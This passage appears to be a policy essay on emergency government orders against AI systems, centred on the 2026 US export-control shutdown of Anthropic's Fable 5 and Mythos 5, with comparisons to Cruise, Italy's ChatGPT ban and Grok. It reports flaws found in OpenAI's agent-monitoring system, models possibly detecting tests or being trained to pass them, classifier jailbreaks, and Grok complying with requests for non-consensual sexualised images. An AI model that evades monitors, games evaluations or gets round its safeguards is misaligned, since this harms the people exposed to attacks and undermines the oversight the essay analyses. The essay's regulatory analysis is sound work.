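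Whatever evidence a regulator chooses, someone other than the developer should check the fix. In a pilot review in July and August 2026, evaluators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That was acceptable in a voluntary pilot, but the conditions for lifting an immediate order should include a second visit to check the fix.

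### Secrecy and security

Developers have real reasons to limit access. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking their secrets to rivals. After Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining exactly what was speeding up the company's research would be commercially sensitive and might also show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. In the same statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

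Both are good arguments against publishing everything, but weaker ones against showing it to a regulator. Drug inspectors routinely see trade secrets, and a US federal employee who reveals them commits a crime. The more awkward problem is that an AI inspector might later work for a rival and remember what they saw. A regulator could ban inspectors from joining a developer for a year or two after leaving, but that would make the job less attractive to people who are already scarce and could earn far more elsewhere.

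Theft is a separate danger because someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and each additional copy or connection gives a thief another opportunity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors can study a model's internals without taking a copy away, for instance by working in a secure room at the developer's site. In OpenAI's pilot, which followed this approach, the two evaluators had escorts on site and used company devices that never left the premises.

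The drawback is that the company can see what its inspectors are looking at. At Upper Big Branch, managers used a few minutes' warning to hide hazards. A developer that knows which tests an inspector is running could train its next model to pass them, or do so unintentionally if records of the tests ended up in its training data. A regulator should therefore keep some tests secret and run them on equipment the developer can't monitor. The two sides would have to agree on the security of that equipment before an emergency.

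Tests can also be dangerous, as the Mythos 5 incident showed. When a model runs without its safeguards, a mistake in the test environment can expose other people's computers. Anthropic has temporarily stopped many of the tests that give models internet access, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. That seems sensible, but a model without internet access may find it easier to work out that it is being tested. Regulators will need people who can build test environments that are both secure and realistic, which even leading developers and the British institute have found difficult.

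Evaluators are getting better terms for publishing their findings. In the OpenAI pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In its November review of Anthropic, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any important finding depended on the redactions. Under the October agreement, METR can publish assessments without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how it builds its models.

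Anthropic and OpenAI chose to allow all of this. Google and Meta have also let METR assess the AI agents they use internally, in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The developers that volunteer are probably not the ones a regulator most needs to inspect, and even they may stop volunteering when an evaluator's findings could lead to a shutdown. A regulator with a legal right of access could require the same terms from every developer. It could start by asking for them when there is no emergency, so that its staff already know how to use the logs when they have to decide within hours whether to stop a model.

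## Orders already issued against AI systems

Authorities have rarely stopped an AI system that the public was already using. Four cases are documented well enough to compare, and in each the authority acted before a court ruled.

| Order | Main evidence | From trigger to order | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, March 2023 | A data leak and missing privacy information | 10 days | OpenAI restored the service after four weeks |
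| California, Cruise's driverless cars, October 2023 | Video of a crash, part of which the state saw late | 22 days | The owner closed the business before regaining its permits |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok, January 2026 | Images that anyone could see on X | About two weeks | Both countries restored access within about three weeks |
| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Companies' reports that users could get around a safeguard | One day | The government lifted the order after 18 days |

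The American order was the fastest, and the only one of the four prompted by what a frontier model might help attackers do.

### How two Anthropic models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

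Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

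The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned a national security threat without giving details. The formal letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

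On this timeline, the 90-minute deadline came before the order and expired nearly three hours before the letter arrived, although several accounts describe it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. The government therefore tried asking first, as an OSHA inspector would. But Anthropic says nobody had told it what the threat was, whereas an employer can see the scaffold the inspector is pointing at.

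According to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He didn't explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

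### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two export control powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence if a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It can do so through a private "is-informed" letter, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

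Nobody had used these powers to control access to an AI model before. The department had said in advice published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't cover it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still considered the government's authority plausible. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

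The courts never decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, but the case was dismissed after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future commerce secretary could therefore send a similar letter without knowing whether it was lawful, and the company receiving it would have to decide within hours whether to obey.

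Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). That is one reason the department could act so quickly, but it also meant nobody outside the department had to confirm that the evidence justified the order.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the administration's fullest public account the day after the shutdown. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports him as saying that a trusted partner had bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and the cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said officials then imposed the controls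 reluctantly and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw.

Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also denied refusing to act. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first insisted that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing (*They screwed us*, 2026).

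Both versions could be partly true. If Anthropic's engineers already knew about the technique and thought it was harmless, they may well have told officials that there was nothing to fix. Officials who believed a cyberweapon was loose would have taken that as a refusal.

After the shutdown, Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same things. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

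Katie Moussouris, an outside specialist who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she thought Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls.

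The public evidence about Amazon's technique favours Anthropic. The company named the models it tested, so others could check the comparison, while the government has published no technical evidence. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the outcome, and it chose the reviewer, Moussouris, who examined only Amazon's report. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. If one of the other five showed officials something worse, Moussouris's review and Anthropic's tests may not have covered it.

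The most worrying finding on the public record came from Britain's AI Security Institute. Xander Davies, who works there, wrote on 9 June that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass, which would unlock many kinds of harmful help instead of one narrow task. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the team got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had yet found a universal bypass. But the British result would have been a better reason to pause Fable 5 than Amazon's, and no official has publicly cited it.

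The American government did have its own testers. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, and when pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days before its release. The department may have learned something new between the approval and the order, or it may have become more worried once other companies started calling.

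Distrust of Anthropic probably made officials quicker to act. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A few weeks before the order, the White House had threatened export controls after a foreign telecommunications company it suspected of ties to China got access to Mythos. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had influenced the order. However, the order applied only to Anthropic, even though an open letter from security experts and Anthropic's own tests indicated that rival models could do similar work.

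The underlying disagreement between the two sides was about how much harm an order could prevent. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, taking Fable 5 offline removed almost none of the danger from this technique, and even certainty about the bypass would not have justified the shutdown. If the bypass gave access to everything Mythos could do, attackers had no equivalent, and stopping the model for a few days on incomplete evidence was reasonable. An official could have tested this in an afternoon by running the same requests through other models. The public record does not show whether anyone in government did so before the letter went out.

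### The partial release and the lifting

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, mainly US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed offline. He also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic.

The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government was worried about who could use the model, since Mythos 5 depends on vetting its users and Fable 5 depends on its classifiers. It also suggests that a more precise order was possible. For instance, Lutnick could have exempted Anthropic's staff on the first day. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

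Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity.

Most of these terms have little to do with the bypass. Sacks had said publicly that fixing the flaw would be enough, but the June 12 letter only explained how to apply for a licence. Anthropic therefore had to negotiate its release while its best products were offline, which gave the government a lot of bargaining power. If the order had stated its release criteria, as the FRONTIER Act would require, the government would have found it harder to add conditions later.

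### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The company also says, without giving figures, that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

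A 99% block rate sounds close to complete, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic monitors use of the model, so it might well notice someone making 100 attempts. The partial answers that get through may also be useless. Still, the figure covers one technique that the company knew about and trained against. It is almost no guide to how long a skilled tester would need to find a different one, which matters more for safety.

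This fix was narrow, like a nursing home correcting only the care of the one resident an inspector cited, but it may have been the only fix available. Anthropic, Moussouris and most other specialists agree that nobody can currently make a model immune to every bypass. If officials had insisted on removing the underlying cause, Fable 5 would never have come back, nor would any rival model held to the same standard.

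When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's account is right, the fix has prevented very little harm, because an attacker who triggers the new classifier may still get a model that can do the same work. If the government's account is right, Opus 4.8 can't match Mythos, and the fix could have prevented a lot of harm.

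The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million coding requests are malicious. A classifier that catches 99 of them but also flags 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 harmless requests, roughly 100 for each malicious one it blocks. Users still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so a mistake is usually just a nuisance, though it could be a real loss to someone trying to secure a hospital's software.

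Anthropic later reduced these interruptions. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The new classifiers may be better at distinguishing attackers from programmers, or they may let more attacks through. We can't tell which from the number of interventions alone. To check whether the June fix still worked, a regulator would have had to repeat its tests in September.

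The commitments on future access could matter more than the classifier. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to assign staff to work with them, and to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses. That should improve the evidence for the next decision. But the government had also tested Fable 5 before its release, so lack of access doesn't explain what went wrong in June. Officials and the company had no agreed way to decide how serious a bypass was.

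Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, which Anthropic published soon after the redeployment, assessors give a bypass points for four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

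The total score places the bypass in one of five levels, from "informational" to "critical". A bypass that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools is rated "informational" regardless of its other scores. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably have received that rating.

A shared scale would have helped in June by letting the two sides at least argue about the same question. But if danger is measured against whatever else is available, the baseline rises each time a developer releases a more capable model with imperfect safeguards, and the next developer can say that its own model adds nothing new. Every model could pass while attackers' tools kept getting better. A government would also need a way to deal with a dangerous ability that several models share, probably by issuing the same order to all of their developers.

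The order got Anthropic to act quickly on the reported flaw and to promise the government more access, but it is unclear whether it made anyone safer. No public evidence links the technique to an attack before the shutdown, and 18 days without an attack would prove very little. The order may have prevented harm that only classified evidence would reveal.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used the model it had to recall. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight during vital research. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while attackers could keep using other models. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Financial Times that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the job, because they cut off allied governments just when those governments needed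 the models for cyber defence.

The financial damage to Anthropic seems to have been modest. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company listed the order as a risk in its share prospectus and warned that similar action could happen again, but gives no figure for lost revenue. A forecaster in FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) thought that lifting the order had undone most of the damage to the company's prospects. Anthropic priced its share offering on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than that forecaster had expected. A smaller developer with only one model might not have survived the same order.

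The order may have a more lasting effect on foreign customers. The R Street Institute argued that it drew attention to the risk of depending on American AI, and French politicians urged Europeans to support domestic developers such as Mistral. If customers move to models with weaker safeguards, the order could eventually make attacks easier, though there is no evidence yet that many have moved.

The order also affected other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process for reviewing new models. A regulator would hope for this deterrent effect, but it works well only if companies know what will trigger an order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that in mid-October the administration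 still hadn't published its framework for model releases.

Researchers may also become more reluctant to report what they find. Amazon told Anthropic about a flaw, and within days Amazon's own staff were joking that their company had "snitched". Anthropic tried to encourage reports by launching a programme through which researchers can submit new bypasses. It has also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality, according to HSF Kramer (2026). That might let Anthropic obey a similar order without cutting off every user, though users would lose some privacy.

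### California and Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV later said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver, with immediate effect, because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented safety information.

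Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably stopped officials from seeing it properly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting. The Cruise staff in the room didn't mention it because they had decided to rely on the video to show it.

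The three weeks between the crash and the order were therefore partly due to the DMV's limited access to evidence. The DMV could suspend the permits on its own authority, and did so within two weeks of getting the full video. If it had been able to download the car's records directly on 3 October, it might have suspended the permits before the cars had driven for another three weeks. An AI regulator that learns about an incident from a developer's presentation would have the same problem, even if nobody lied.

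Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days after the order, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. The dragging had happened because the car misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. The new software was meant to keep the car still after a similar crash. Cruise also replaced its leaders. Quinn Emanuel blamed the company's failure to be open about the crash on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

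No one can say whether those changes would have made Cruise's driverless cars safer. The company never got its California permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. Taking the cars off the road prevented any crashes they would have caused, but people presumably made many of the same trips in cars with human drivers, who also crash.

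The stoppage hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to the state's utilities commission. The total of about $2.1 million was trivial for a company that had been spending well over $1 billion a year. Losing permission to operate, and the loss of trust that came with it, did much more to bring down its management.

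California's powers were also quite blunt. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The state has since moved towards milder and more precise powers. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, police can send a driverless car's manufacturer a notice when the car breaks a traffic rule. The DMV has also drawn up rules for restricting a fleet's size, its speed, or the places and weather in which it operates. Such powers could let the department keep a company's cars out of a difficult district without shutting down the whole service, although they wouldn't have helped it see the missing footage.

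### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' personal data, ten days after a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, produced false information about people, and didn't check users' ages. It gave the company 20 days to explain what it was doing about these problems. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once.

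This order rested on stronger evidence than the American one because most of the alleged failings were visible from outside, such as ChatGPT not asking for a user's age. About two weeks later, the Garante set out conditions for lifting the order, with deadlines, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after meeting the first of them.

OpenAI published more information about its use of personal data, let people in Europe object to their data being used for training, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's permission. It also offered to delete false information about people, but told the Garante that it couldn't yet correct the errors. The bug that had leaked the data was fixed before the order.

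Some of these changes gave people real choices, such as an objection form, which can prevent a company from using someone's data. The age check was much weaker because a child could give a false answer, and the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of September to introduce a better system. The order quickly improved notices and forms, but when the service came back, the model could still make up facts about people, which was a harder technical problem to fix.

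Italy's ChatGPT ban is also the only one of the four orders that economists have studied closely for its effect on users. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools to get around internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Many Italians apparently kept using ChatGPT by hiding their location.

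The halving of output attracted a lot of attention, but later work by the same researchers gives a reason to doubt it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. This larger study suggests that the ban's overall effect on productivity was smaller and more mixed. Neither paper measured whether the order reduced harm to privacy, which was the reason for issuing it.

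The evasion matters for other AI regulators because a block in one country could do little to stop a determined attacker if an ordinary programmer could get around it in two days. The American order was harder to avoid because Anthropic turned its models off everywhere.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, about 20 months after the order, for failings that included training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and not reporting the leak. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then, the order had long since led OpenAI to make changes to get ChatGPT back online, and the company had no practical reason to undo them.

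### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its AI system, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026. Days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

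This case could have been the best test of an immediate order against an AI system, because the harm was unusually easy to count. Reuters came closest to running one. After X announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves or colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often warning it that the person hadn't agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With samples this small, the fall could easily be due to chance.

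Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing images in such large numbers. X seems to have dealt with the public part of the problem, but people using the chatbot privately could still get much of what they asked for. That may have spared many victims some public humiliation, but it left them exposed to anyone who wanted the pictures for blackmail.

These results can't show what the two blocks achieved, because Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and many other officials were pressing X in the same few weeks, and advertisers and the public were angry too. The two sets of figures also can't be compared as before and after, because the campaign group counted images posted on X, while Reuters measured how often Grok obeyed a request.

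The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok in January, under the Digital Services Act. The EU has since banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security. A regulator enforcing that ban could repeat Reuters' test through both the public account and the private chatbot, sending a few thousand requests before and after an order, and know within a week whether the order had worked.
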